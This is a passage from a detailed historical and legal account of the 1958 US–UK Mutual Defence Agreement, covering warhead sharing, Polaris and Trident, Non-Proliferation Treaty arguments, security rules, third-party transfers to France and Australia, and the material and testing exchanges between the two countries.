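The notes relied on the Mutual Defense Assistance Agreement of January 1950, which covered general military aid. Its name is similar to that of the Mutual Defence Agreement, which has probably added to the confusion about which agreement covered what. In November 1958, three months after the Mutual Defence Agreement took effect, a member of Parliament asked how the control of Thor differed from the terms in the notes. Sandys replied that nothing had changed (Hansard, 1958).

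### Red Snow

Red Snow was a hydrogen-bomb warhead that Britain made from an American design, the W28, which armed the Mark 28 bomb. The Mark 28 impressed British designers because it was lighter than their own Green Grass warhead and used much less fissile material. They adapted the design for British production and fitted Red Snow into an RAF bomb, Yellow Sun Mark 2. Each Yellow Sun Mark 2 cost £500,000, compared with £1,200,000 for a Mark 1 with Green Grass.

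The United States supplied information to improve Britain's ability to make weapons, which was the purpose of Article II.B. Britain built, owned and guarded the bombs, and its prime minister could order their use without American permission. Article V.B did not apply because no American weapon changed hands.

The same American design reached Britain in two ways. British Valiant bombers carried Mark 28 bombs under Project E, but the United States could withdraw them. Red Snow, which Britain built from the same design, provided a similar capability that the United States could not take away. A rule against transferring complete weapons therefore did little to limit British nuclear independence, and may have encouraged it, because weapons that Britain built from American designs were not in American custody.

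The rule meant that Britain needed an industry that could make the weapon. Congress had a country with such an industry in mind when it set the substantial progress test. The W28 drawings would have been much less useful than a finished bomb, at least at first, to a country without weapons factories.

### Polaris and Trident

After the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy, Kennedy met Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962 and agreed to supply submarine-launched Polaris missiles. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. The United States would sell the missiles, launch tubes and fire-control equipment, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads.

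Under the text published by the UK Foreign Office (1963), the missiles would come with enough specifications, blueprints and manuals for Britain to install, operate and maintain the equipment. Britain would also get documents that let it manufacture items when it needed them for repairs or modifications. But the US Navy gave a British mission a list of subjects that were off limits, including penetration aids, which help warheads get past missile defences.

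Britain received warhead information under the Mutual Defence Agreement. Designers at Aldermaston, the British government's weapons laboratory, knew about the warhead for an earlier version of Polaris but not the W58, the warhead for the newer version Britain wanted. After the Americans cleared the information for release, a British team led by John Challens spent three days in January 1963 at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California learning about the W58. The sales agreement did not yet exist, so the visit is a clear example of design information passing under II.B separately from the missile.

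Britain paid a five per cent surcharge on Polaris equipment towards American development costs. When it chose Trident to replace Polaris, the two governments amended the sales agreement in 1982, substituting a payment of $116 million for the surcharge and removing the exclusion of penetration aids. President Joe Biden mentioned American commitments on Trident separately from support for Britain's atomic weapon programme in his 2024 letter to Congress on the amended Mutual Defence Agreement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

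At Nassau, Macmillan had promised to use the Polaris force for the defence of the Western alliance except where Britain's "supreme national interests" were at stake. The exception left the final decision with the British government, and American custody never applied because the warheads were British. The arrangements for the different weapons were as follows:

| Weapon | Owner and custodian of the warhead | Who could authorise use | Legal instrument |
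|---|---|---|---|
| Project E bombs | United States | Britain, but only after the president released them | 1957 memorandum of understanding |
| Thor | United States | Both governments jointly | Exchange of notes, February 1958 |
| Red Snow | Britain | Britain | Mutual Defence Agreement |
| Polaris and Trident | Britain | Britain | Sales agreement of 1963, as amended, for the missiles; Mutual Defence Agreement for help with the warheads |

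### Does the Agreement breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The difference between a complete weapon and help with making one became important in international law in 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Britain and the United States are both parties, came into force. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the text. Article I bans a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. It also bans helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them, but Britain counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

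Critics argue that the Agreement violates both articles. The UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), an early day motion submitted in the House of Commons in September 2024, made this case against extending the Agreement indefinitely. Members use early day motions mainly to put an opinion on record, and 27 of the 650 members signed this one.

The fullest legal argument is twenty years older. In 2004, when part of the Agreement was about to expire, three disarmament and peace organisations asked two lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, for advice. The lawyers' opinion, the Acronym Institute's *Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, found it "strongly arguable" that renewal would breach the treaty. They relied on Article VI and largely accepted that the Agreement did not break Article I.

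British ministers have consistently defended the Agreement under Article I of the treaty. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, told Parliament in 2001 that transfers of special nuclear material did not involve weapons and so did not contravene the treaty (Hansard (2001)). In a 2014 debate, David Lidington, the minister for Europe, argued that Britain did not receive weapons under the Agreement, that its Article V expressly prohibited transferring them, and that Article I of the treaty referred in particular to transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states (Parallel Parliament, *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2014)).

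His last point is weak, because the ban on transferring weapons applies to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes Britain. Only the ban on assistance is limited to non-nuclear-weapon states. Lidington also described what Britain received as know-how and "some non-lethal elements, such as propulsion systems", although Article III bis also allows the transfer of weapon parts and fissile material.

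His conclusion on Article I is still right, because the treaty does not prohibit transfers of designs, parts or materials between two nuclear-weapon states. Even supplying nearly everything needed for a weapon does not seem to count as transferring it "indirectly". If help with manufacture already counted as an indirect transfer, the treaty would hardly need a separate ban on assistance, and its drafters limited that ban to helping countries without nuclear weapons.

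Singh and Chinkin noticed another possible gap, because V.B prohibits transfers of "atomic weapons" but does not mention other explosive devices. The Agreement's definition mostly closes this gap, since it counts a device for developing or testing a weapon as an atomic weapon. The definition might not cover an explosive for digging canals, but there is no sign that either government wanted to supply one under a military agreement.

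The argument over Article VI is harder to settle. Singh and Chinkin argued that renewing the Agreement created a new treaty, which had to be consistent with the parties' existing obligations. They interpreted those obligations in light of the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking", given at a conference in 2000, to eliminate their arsenals. They also cited the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. Article III bis is meant to improve British weapons and readiness, and President Bush had told Congress that he wanted to help Britain maintain a credible nuclear force. In their view, this meant continuing the weapons programme when Article VI required progress towards ending it.

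Lidington replied that Britain had cut its arsenal from a peak of about 460 warheads in the late 1970s and planned to hold no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. He also cited Britain's support for a ban on nuclear tests and for talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons. This evidence has since weakened. In 2021 the government abandoned the planned reduction and raised the ceiling to 260. When a member of the Lords committee asked in 2024 what Britain had done for disarmament in the previous ten years, Pitt-Rashid offered to send the details in writing.

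Article VI requires negotiation but does not forbid a state from maintaining or improving its weapons while it negotiates. Britain could fail to negotiate in good faith without American help, or negotiate seriously while the Agreement remained in force. The Agreement is therefore better understood as evidence about Britain's intentions than as a breach in itself. Making it indefinite strengthens the critics' evidence, but the UK government told other treaty members in 2025 that it would keep a minimum deterrent only for as long as global security conditions required. No court has decided the point. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that the Marshall Islands had brought against Britain under Article VI, because the court lacked jurisdiction.

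Arrangements like Project E raise a harder question under Article I, because they involve complete weapons and possible control over them. Britain decided in 2025 to buy F-35A aircraft, which can carry American B61-12 nuclear bombs. Chinkin and Arimatsu (2025) argue that the purchase breaches the treaty. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, calls the legality of such nuclear sharing an "intractable problem". As long as Americans keep custody of the bombs and the president has not released them, the United States can say that it has transferred neither a weapon nor control of one. This would be much harder to argue once a British pilot took off with an American bomb.

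## Security conditions and limits on passing information on

Since neither country can take back a secret it has shared, the Agreement relies on promises about how the recipient will protect and use what it receives. These promises are in Articles V to VIII and bind both countries equally. Their original wording is in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). It draws heavily on the 1955 agreement on information for planning and training, which has very similar clauses on security standards, channels, access and passing information to other countries (UK Government, *Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes*, 1955).

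### What the two governments promised in 1958

Article VI.A requires "full security protection" for shared information, materials and equipment. Neither country may protect them less strictly than the joint security arrangements required when the Agreement took effect on 4 August 1958. Without this minimum, a later government could save money by relaxing its checks on staff, making secrets it had received years earlier less safe. The current text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, keeps that date. The recipient must also follow the security arrangements that now apply, which matters for computer networks because a 1958 standard does little to protect them.

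Under Article VI.B, classified information travels only through channels that the two governments have agreed. Officials can then check that they have approved an item before it leaves and can find out later exactly what the other side has. Scientists sometimes share information informally, and nobody records what they say. Sir William Penney, who ran Aldermaston until 1959, reportedly learned a great deal about the American programme over dinners with friends from the Manhattan Project. Nuclear secrets needed their own channels because the American committee that controlled the release of other military information to foreign countries had no authority over Restricted Data on weapons, according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*.

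Article VI.C forbids the recipient to show the information to unauthorised people. The supplier can also limit how widely the information circulates, specify which categories of people may see it, and add any other restriction it thinks necessary. Fuchs and Maclean both had official access to the secrets they saw, so a ban on disclosure to unauthorised people would not have stopped them. Restricting a design to the few people who need it can reduce what any one spy could betray. The United States could, for example, open a warhead design to specialists at Aldermaston but not to diplomats in Maclean's position, though Britain would still choose and vet the specialists.

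Article V.C allows the recipient to use the information only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless both countries agree to a civil use. Both countries hoped to sell nuclear power stations abroad, and without this rule either could have given its own companies the other's military secrets.

Read strictly, V.C would also stop Britain from using American designs to prepare for a war that only Britain wanted to fight. Such a war was plausible less than two years after Suez. But the Agreement does not assign anyone to decide whether a plan serves both countries, and a British prime minister could order the use of Red Snow without asking Washington. The clause therefore probably limited commercial use more firmly than military use.

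Article VIII commits the two governments to agreed classification policies. If Britain published a fact that the United States still kept secret, Soviet scientists could read it. R. A. Butler, answering for the prime minister, told Parliament that Britain, Canada and the United States had used a joint declassification guide since April 1946 and revised it by agreement after periodic conferences (Hansard, 1957). The guide was thus older than the McMahon Act, and it remained in use while the United States refused to share weapon designs. Butler hoped that the same procedures would continue under the new Agreement (Hansard, 1958).

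### No inspections and no penalties

The published Agreement does not let either country inspect the other's laboratories or check its personnel files, and it sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promises. The current text requires both governments to keep accounts of the nuclear material they exchange, which officials can weigh and count. Such accounts would not work for information, because a spy can copy a drawing without removing the original.

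The two countries may have agreed to inspections in documents that are not public. The published treaty does not reproduce the separate security arrangements mentioned in VI.A, and parts of the Agreement itself are secret. The British government has withheld those parts because of "the necessity for great confidentiality" and because publication might help other countries to build weapons, according to Military Wiki's *1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement*. A record of an early meeting between the two countries' weapon experts also refers to a technical annex that is not in the published text.

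Before 1958, British ministers denied that Americans had any direct part in British security. In May 1955 Nigel Birch, the minister of works, told a member of Parliament that no FBI agents worked in British atomic establishments (Hansard, 1955). In July Tony Benn, a Labour member, asked how much involvement American security officers would have in screening British atomic workers under the new agreement on atomic information. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, replied, "None, Sir" (Hansard, 1955).

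Britain apparently let an American official study its security system as a whole, even though it did not let Americans vet its employees. AEC meeting notes from the spring of 1956 record that a Captain Waters had recently surveyed the system and gave the commissioners a favourable report.

A British scientist who leaked an American design would face prosecution under Britain's Official Secrets Acts, and an American who leaked a British one would face it under American law. A government that neglected its security would break the Agreement, but no court could fine it. Under the UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), the two countries settle disagreements by consulting each other, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms", which rules out arbitration.

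The supplier's main sanction is to stop sharing information. Article I lets the supplier judge each exchange for itself, so it can withhold further secrets without proving that the recipient mishandled earlier ones. This threat works well against a country that expects to need more help, but it is weaker if the recipient already has everything it wants, and it cannot protect secrets that have already leaked.

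It is also much more useful to the United States than to Britain. Benn complained of a similar imbalance in 1955. He said the agreement allowed for future changes in American law but not in British law, and that nothing prevented Congress from making its law more restrictive. Eden said he was aware of this but hoped for further relaxation. The 1958 text is formally more even, since each country cooperates in accordance with its own laws, but Congress could still tighten the rules without consulting Britain.

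### The 1956 dispute over British security

Two years before the Agreement, American politicians had argued about whether Britain met the security standards in the 1955 text. Britain had already changed its vetting, partly because a Soviet spy ring was discovered in Canada in 1945 and partly because ministers hoped better vetting would persuade Washington to share nuclear secrets again. In the 1940s it used negative vetting, in which officials looked more closely at someone only if the security services already had a reason for suspicion. It then introduced positive vetting, which meant asking about everyone's family, politics and character.

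The dispute began over submarine reactors. In January 1956 Herbert Brownell, the US attorney general, ruled that the administration could legally negotiate to give Britain information about them. That spring Waters reported favourably on British security, but Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, wanted a second opinion and asked the FBI how the British system compared with the American one. In June the governments signed an amendment, published by the UK Foreign Office, that kept a general ban on exchanging militarily important reactor data but exempted certain military reactors.

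Members of the Joint Committee objected that the 1954 Act did not permit the exchange and that Britain's security was not good enough. On 27 July Anderson told Eisenhower that the committee had voted unanimously to recommend suspending the arrangement until Congress could consider it further. The committee did not object to sharing information on "package power" reactors, small plants that also had civilian uses.

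The legible parts of Anderson's letter do not mention British security, although he wrote that the committee's reasons were too extensive to set out in full. The letter is therefore better evidence for the legal objection than for the security one. Eisenhower withdrew the offer as a presidential election approached.

The objections did not last long. In March 1957 Thomas Galbraith, a navy minister, said that talks on the procedure for exchanging submarine information would start the following month (Hansard, 1957). By July Reginald Maudling had told the Commons that detailed arrangements for sending the information were in place (Hansard, 1957). Congress had not yet changed the law, and neither minister mentioned any improvement in British security.

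The episode suggests that a security standard is only partly technical when no independent body decides whether a country meets it. An official who had studied the British system thought well of it, but a committee that disliked the deal could still raise doubts. The 1958 Agreement kept this weakness, because it reset the minimum standard to a new date but left each government to judge whether the other met it.

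### How well the system has worked since 1958

The best-known allegation of a leak under the Agreement came from Senator Anderson, who said on 2 June 1961 that American secrets about submarine propulsion had gone from Britain to Russia. HMS Dreadnought, which had an American reactor, was then nearing completion. When the Labour MP Edward Short raised the allegation later that year, Macmillan answered that "the security of H.M.S. 'Dreadnought' has not been compromised" and that there was no evidence of a leak. He also cited a press report in which the American authorities contradicted Anderson (the exchange is in Hansard).

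Anderson had some reason to be suspicious. In January 1961 British police had arrested members of a Soviet spy ring that was getting documents from a naval research base at Portland, England. The documents reportedly included details of the submarine Dreadnought, but those details may not have concerned its reactor, so this does not show that American propulsion technology reached Moscow.

Macmillan had an interest in denying a leak. The American denial is somewhat stronger evidence, because the secrets were American, but the officials who had approved the sale also had reason to defend it. The American government's later behaviour is better evidence. Less than two years after Anderson's allegation, American scientists were explaining the W58 warhead to a British team. Either the administration did not believe that Britain had lost important secrets, or it thought the partnership was worth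 the risk.

Cooperation on submarine reactors did stop. Jones (2021), in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*, finds none between the original sale and the mid-1990s, when the two navies began exchanging senior officers. Jones's account suggests that it stopped because Britain no longer needed the help, rather than as a punishment for poor security. Rolls-Royce designed and built the reactors for 31 of Britain's first 32 nuclear submarines.

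Soviet espionage continued. In 1993 a British court convicted Michael Smith of spying for Moscow. Smith was an electronics engineer who had earlier worked on the fuze of the WE.177, a British nuclear bomb. His case shows that someone with a security clearance could still betray secrets from the British weapons programme decades after the Agreement. It does not show that he passed on any American information.

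Outsiders cannot judge the system's overall record from a few known cases, since a government that discovers a leak may have reason to keep quiet about it. They also cannot read all of the rules. In 2014 the two governments amended the Agreement to match their current practice on personnel security and other subjects, according to a White House statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. President Barack Obama told Congress in a message published by the White House (2014) that he was sending the amendment's classified portions separately.

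### What changed in 2024

The 2024 amendment is best known for making the Agreement indefinite, but much of its text is about protecting information. The current rules differ from those of 1958 in several ways:

| Subject | 1958 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Classified information | Also controlled unclassified information and export-controlled technical data |
| Lowest British marking that counts as classified | Confidential | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
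| Publication | Controls on patent applications | Review under both countries' rules before any publication that uses or derives from shared information |
| Passing information to another country | The supplier authorises it, or has already shared the same information with that country | The same, but the authorisation must meet the legal requirements for a direct transfer |
| Disagreements | No procedure | Consultation only |

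Secret programmes produce much unclassified information. A single parts list or maintenance manual might reveal little, but a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from thousands of them. Earlier amendments had already extended the agreement to some unclassified nuclear information, as the 2014 text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials shows. The 2024 amendment added technical data that either country's export laws restrict, along with other unclassified information that its rules protect. The receiving country must protect all of this at least as well as the country that supplied it does.

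The amended Agreement counts British documents marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE as classified and requires the United States to follow handling procedures that the two governments set out in a separate document. In 2014 Britain abolished its "Confidential" level and reduced its system to three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. It marks the more sensitive documents at the lowest level OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The United States has no equivalent, so an American official who received such a document might otherwise have treated it as unclassified. If either country renames its markings again, the two governments can update the definitions in writing without amending the treaty.

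The rule on publication guards against indirect leaks. A British physicist could write a paper that quotes no American document but reports results she could have reached only with American data, and an expert reader might work backwards to that data. The 1958 text controlled patent applications based on shared secrets but had no similar rule for scientific papers. Such a paper must now go through both countries' review processes and comply with both countries' laws before publication. In practice, this gives American officials considerable influence over what British weapon scientists can publish about their own work.

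Information could also leak through private suppliers. If Britain wants to buy weapon components from an American company, it must first tell the US government, which checks whether the order is lawful and whether it involves information shared under the Agreement. The same applies to American orders from British companies. In 1959 this check covered only classified information, but the 2024 amendment extended it to everything the two governments share under the Agreement.

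### The third-party rule

Article VII bars the recipient from passing what it receives to another nation or an international organisation unless the supplier authorises it. Congress would have had little reason to write the substantial progress test if a country that failed it could get the same designs from London. This restriction on passing information on also lets the United States keep track of which governments have its secrets.

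The 1958 text let Britain share an item without permission only if the United States told it that the receiving country already had that item from Washington. Article VII also begins with a provision that nothing in the Agreement prevents either country from cooperating with others on defence, so Britain may work with any country as long as it does not use American secrets to do so.

The present version makes permission harder to give, because the United States must confirm that it has met every requirement of its own law for giving the item directly to the third country, including approval by the competent authorities. A president therefore could not lawfully send weapon designs through Britain to an ally that did not qualify for them.

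Decades of cooperation have made it harder to decide what the rule covers. Article VII applies to information that the supplier "made available", but British scientists have spent more than sixty years combining American ideas with their own, and a modern British design may contain both. For mixed nuclear material, Article VII now follows Article III bis, so Britain may pass some on as long as it keeps an equivalent amount. The same approach doesn't work for information, because nobody can set aside an equivalent amount of knowledge.

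A 1974 CIA assessment of the spread of nuclear weapons, quoted by Military Wiki, concluded that Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology was in many cases "based on technology received from the US" and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. This was an American agency's opinion, not a legal ruling, and "in many cases" implies that some of the technology may have been wholly British. But a British government that disagreed and passed technology on without permission would have risked losing access to future American secrets.

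### France

France is the most obvious country with which Britain might want to share nuclear secrets, and it was already seeking British help with its weapons programme before the Agreement existed. When Eisenhower and Macmillan met in October 1957, they decided neither to assist the French programme nor actively to hinder it.

Britain and France now cooperate closely. Under the 2010 Teutates treaty, they established a joint test facility in France called EPURE. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they said that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and they set up a steering group to manage the work. On 20 and 21 October 2026, British Typhoon fighters joined a French nuclear exercise for the first time, escorting French Rafale jets on a simulated nuclear strike. No nuclear weapons were involved, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear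 defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026).

The exercise is an easy case because a pilot does not need to know how an American warhead works to escort a French aircraft, and Article VII expressly protects ordinary defence cooperation. Most discussions about policy and planning are also easy cases, provided that British officials do not reveal American plans they received under the Agreement.

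Technical work is more difficult. The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026) reports that the steering group met in London in November 2026 and agreed that the two countries would cooperate on more technical capabilities and start using each other's national trials facilities. Two countries can share a building and its instruments without sharing their designs, but British warhead scientists have worked with American information for decades and could reveal some of it through what they choose to test or even the questions they ask.

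The Cabinet Office's statement does not mention American consent. Britain may have obtained it privately, the work may involve nothing that came from the United States, or the exception in Article VII may apply. The United States has had its own nuclear cooperation with France since 1961, and if it has already given France an item and tells Britain so, Britain can discuss that item with the French. Britain can respect the limits more easily when it coordinates forces with France than when British and French scientists compare warheads.

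### Australia and AUKUS

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, raises the same problem with submarines. Under its first pillar, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords that the new design will be based on Britain's next submarine and will include American propulsion technology (Hansard, *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence*, 2024).

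Britain could not have offered all of this to Australia by itself. The new submarine would need American parts and data that Article VII covers, even if British reactors, which followed an American one, contained nothing that still counted as American information.

The three governments dealt with the problem by making the United States a party, so Britain did not have to seek its permission for each item. A first agreement, in force from 2022, let them exchange propulsion information for an eighteen-month study. A second also allows Britain and the United States to transfer equipment and nuclear material, including complete, welded power units that contain the reactor fuel. According to Goldsmith, the Ministry of Defence acknowledged that neither the first agreement nor this part of AUKUS would exist without the Mutual Defence Agreement.

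The Netherlands, another close ally, had a very different experience. In about 1970 the Nixon administration was considering whether to share naval propulsion technology with the Dutch. According to a memorandum to the president in the CIA's *Troubles over the Dutch Nuclear Propulsion Issue*, the Joint Committee unanimously opposed any further sharing on national security grounds. Anderson was among the strongest opponents. The committee understood that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the AEC were also opposed, and that only the State Department seemed to be in favour.

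Australia, which has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power industry, was hardly a more qualified recipient than the Netherlands. American policy had changed, largely because of concern about China. The third-party rule let Washington decide in both periods, but it did not make the decision more predictable for an ally that wanted the technology, or for Britain if it hoped to supply it.

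## What the United States received in return

Britain and the United States promised to protect each other's secrets equally well, but in 1958 the United States had far more secrets to share. An exchange can be called reciprocal because both countries owe each other the same legal duties, because they trade things of equal value, or because the larger partner gets back something useful, even if it is worth less than what it gave.

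The Agreement gives both countries the same duties to exchange information. Articles I and II, in the text printed by the United Nations Treaty Series, commit "each Party" to exchange information and apply the same tests to both. No article requires the two countries to provide information of equal value, or requires either to provide anything useful in return. An American official has to decide that an exchange promotes American security, and could conclude that a better-armed Britain promotes it even if Britain sends nothing back. Both countries must also make "substantial and material contributions" to their mutual defence, but Britain could do that with ships and troops.

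The duties to supply hardware were less even. The 1958 text provided for the sale of an American submarine reactor to Britain but not for any British sale in return. In the current text, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, three paragraphs of Article III bis commit the United States to supply Britain and one commits Britain to supply the United States. But the British paragraph covers nuclear material and equipment of any type that the governments agree on, so the number of paragraphs is a poor guide to how uneven the duties are.

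### The first meetings

Weapon scientists from the two countries met in Washington on 27 and 28 August 1958, about three weeks after the Agreement came into force. The heads of all three American weapons laboratories attended: Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, Edward Teller of Livermore and James McRae of Sandia. The British team included Sir Frederick Brundrett, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, and Penney and William Cook from Aldermaston.

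The Americans disclosed nine weapon designs, the Marks 7, 15/39, 19, 25, 27, 28, 31, 33 and 34. The British disclosed seven, including the Green Grass warhead and several devices from Grapple Z, a test series they were then conducting at Christmas Island in the Pacific. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958), the American team provided a written report and added detail orally on subjects such as size, yield and mechanical and electrical design. The British gave the same kinds of information and indicated what they intended to develop next. At the end they described two small fission devices, which the Americans considered "rather sophisticated".

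The AEC told the Joint Committee that Britain was advanced in both fission and thermonuclear weapons, and that some British advances would probably benefit the United States. Macmillan was delighted, and wrote in his diary that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all give". The Americans were especially interested in a British device called Halliard 1, so Cook changed the Grapple Z programme to test it in place of a lighter version.

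The second meeting took place in September at Sandia, in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Later accounts date it to 17–19 September, but the Atomic Energy Commission, reporting within weeks, gave 15–17 September. This time the Americans handed over blueprints, material specifications and experimental results for several warheads, including the one for the first Polaris missiles. They also shared information on two bombs still in development. The British provided similar information on a fission bomb in their stockpile, a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb, a planned lighter one and several smaller devices.

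After this meeting, the AEC gave a more measured assessment, judging that the hydrogen bombs Britain had tested reflected what the United States knew in about 1954–55, which put Britain three or four years behind. In another area, which censors have deleted from the published report, it thought British work was about level with American work of 1956, or slightly ahead of it. The AEC did not want to adopt any British weapon as a whole, but it found "a great deal of interest" in some specific British developments, which it thought might improve American weapons.

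Britain, by contrast, soon copied an entire American design for its Red Snow warhead. John Corner, a British weapon scientist, estimated that the exchange had advanced Britain's knowledge by two years. If he and the AEC were both roughly right, it closed at least half of Britain's gap with the United States in hydrogen bombs.

Two more meetings followed in October. One dealt with instruments for measuring nuclear tests. At the other, sponsored by the Defense Department and the CIA, the two countries compared intelligence on Soviet nuclear weapons before disarmament talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The two countries also invited each other to watch tests. Two Los Alamos scientists saw a large explosion at Christmas Island in September and received details of the British instruments, and the AEC invited British observers to Nevada for a week in October.

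### Were hydrogen bombs excluded at first?

The Atomic Energy Commission report that lists the nine designs from the Washington meeting describes two of them, the Mark 27 and the Mark 28, as thermonuclear. In September the Commission's representatives gave Britain blueprints for the Mark 28. This is hard to reconcile with some accounts of the Agreement, which say that the United States planned to share information only on weapons similar to Britain's own, and that this would exclude hydrogen bombs for the immediate future.

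The Agreement contains no such exclusion. If officials intended one when they signed it in July, they abandoned it by the end of the first meeting, less than eight weeks later. The similarity rule may explain why. By late August Britain had tested several hydrogen bombs and could describe its own designs in detail, so American hydrogen bombs resembled something Britain already had.

### Joint working groups

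After the September meeting, the two sides planned to study what they had received and then choose subjects for further exchanges. They gave much of this work to joint working groups (JOWOGs), each a standing group of specialists in one technical subject. The governments set up at least 15 in 1959.

The groups have covered computer codes, high explosives, the metallurgy of plutonium and uranium, weapon accidents, plutonium fires, the detection of secret tests, high-speed cameras and waste management. Many of these subjects concern safety or measurement, where a smaller laboratory can contribute a good method or an unexpected result even if its weapons are no better. The groups also made exchange depend less on meetings between senior officials, because specialists who had worked together for years knew what to ask for.

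Staff of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which runs Aldermaston, made 2,000 visits to American nuclear facilities between 2007 and 2009, or about thirteen a week if the count covers three full years. Contact had become routine, but the number of visits does not indicate which side learned more.

By 2014 the two countries were also developing some technology together through two "enhanced collaborations", one on warhead safety and the other on warhead electrical systems. *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, which Los Alamos National Laboratory published nearly 65 years after the signing, describes exchanges mainly between AWE and the three American weapons laboratories. It names the W93, a possible new American warhead, as a recent subject of these exchanges.

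The work has since extended to weapons factories and staff. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) lists cooperation on production, the supply of nuclear materials, computer systems and the specialised workforce among its priorities. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that AWE now employs about 7,000 people at Aldermaston.

### Plutonium for uranium and tritium

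The exchange of nuclear materials came closest to an equal trade, because each government supplied something the other wanted. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Tritium decays, so a country that uses it needs fresh supplies. The two countries swapped a further 470 kilograms of plutonium for reasons that remain secret.

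Before the Agreement, the Joint Committee had worried that the United States would pay too much. One proposal would have set the price of British plutonium at $30 a gram when it cost $12 a gram to make. Britain would have made a good profit, but the plutonium might still have been worth $30 a gram to the United States if making more of its own would have cost as much or taken too long.

The barter helped Britain specialise. Britain stopped enriching uranium for military purposes in March 1963 and used much of the American uranium to fuel its growing submarine fleet. By March 2002 it held 21.86 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough to supply its submarines for about 80 years.

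Some of the British plutonium came from civil power reactors. The United States gave assurances that it had not used this civil plutonium in its weapons programme, and used it instead for purposes such as reactor research and making the radioactive element californium. In 1962, however, the United States used British plutonium in its only known weapon test with reactor-grade material. The assurance could still be accurate, because the tested plutonium may have come from reactors that served Britain's military programme.

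### British tests in Nevada

Britain tested 24 nuclear devices underground at the Nevada Test Site between 1962 and 1991. It had considered testing there much earlier. In 1951 Truman backed an arrangement under which Americans would conduct the tests and only selected British scientists would take part. Britain would have had to share its results without receiving American results in return, and would have given up the chance to prove that it could build a bomb alone. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, noted that if the bomb failed to explode on American soil, "we should look very foolish indeed". Britain chose to test in Australia instead.

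The terms were much better in the 1960s. The Agreement does not mention British tests in Nevada, but Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, cited it when he announced the first one in February 1962. Macmillan had asked Kennedy to let Britain test Super Octopus, a design that interested weapon scientists in both countries. A joint working group divided the work. Britain supplied the device and the instruments to measure it, and the United States supplied nearly everything else, including the cables and recording equipment. Both countries received the data.

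The first test, on 1 March 1962, produced an explosion too small for the warhead's intended role. British designers had based the warhead on an American one but used a safer, less powerful explosive. American scientists could still learn how a version of their design performed with a different explosive, without using one of their own devices. A second British test that December succeeded.

The partnership could also cause problems. A test in September 1964 failed because an American-made component was faulty, and Britain had to repeat it a year later. The successful repeat helped Britain save 166 kilograms of plutonium across its Polaris warheads and cut production costs by £2.5 million.

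Testing in Nevada greatly benefited Britain, which had no comparable site at home. The United States gave up time and space there but got results from experiments that its own laboratories had not designed. This exchange continued on a smaller scale after full nuclear testing ended in 1992. In 2002 and 2006, the two countries conducted joint "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, meaning experiments that did not produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

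### Inventions and accidents

The agreement also entitled the United States to rights in British inventions that drew on American information. Suppose an engineer at Aldermaston used a classified American drawing to design a better switch. Under Article IX of the 1958 text in the United Nations Treaty Series, Britain would have to give the United States its rights to the invention in the United States, but would keep a free licence there for government and mutual defence purposes. Britain would keep its rights at home and in other countries, where the United States could use the switch free of charge for the same purposes.

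The rule is broader for inventions that are mainly useful for producing or using nuclear materials or atomic energy. The supplier of the original information gets a free licence for all purposes, including commercial ones, and can let others use the invention. Both governments also give up any claim to compensation. These terms apply as long as the information behind the invention is not yet available for civil use. Without this rule, a country could turn its ally's military secrets into reactor patents and then charge the ally to use them.

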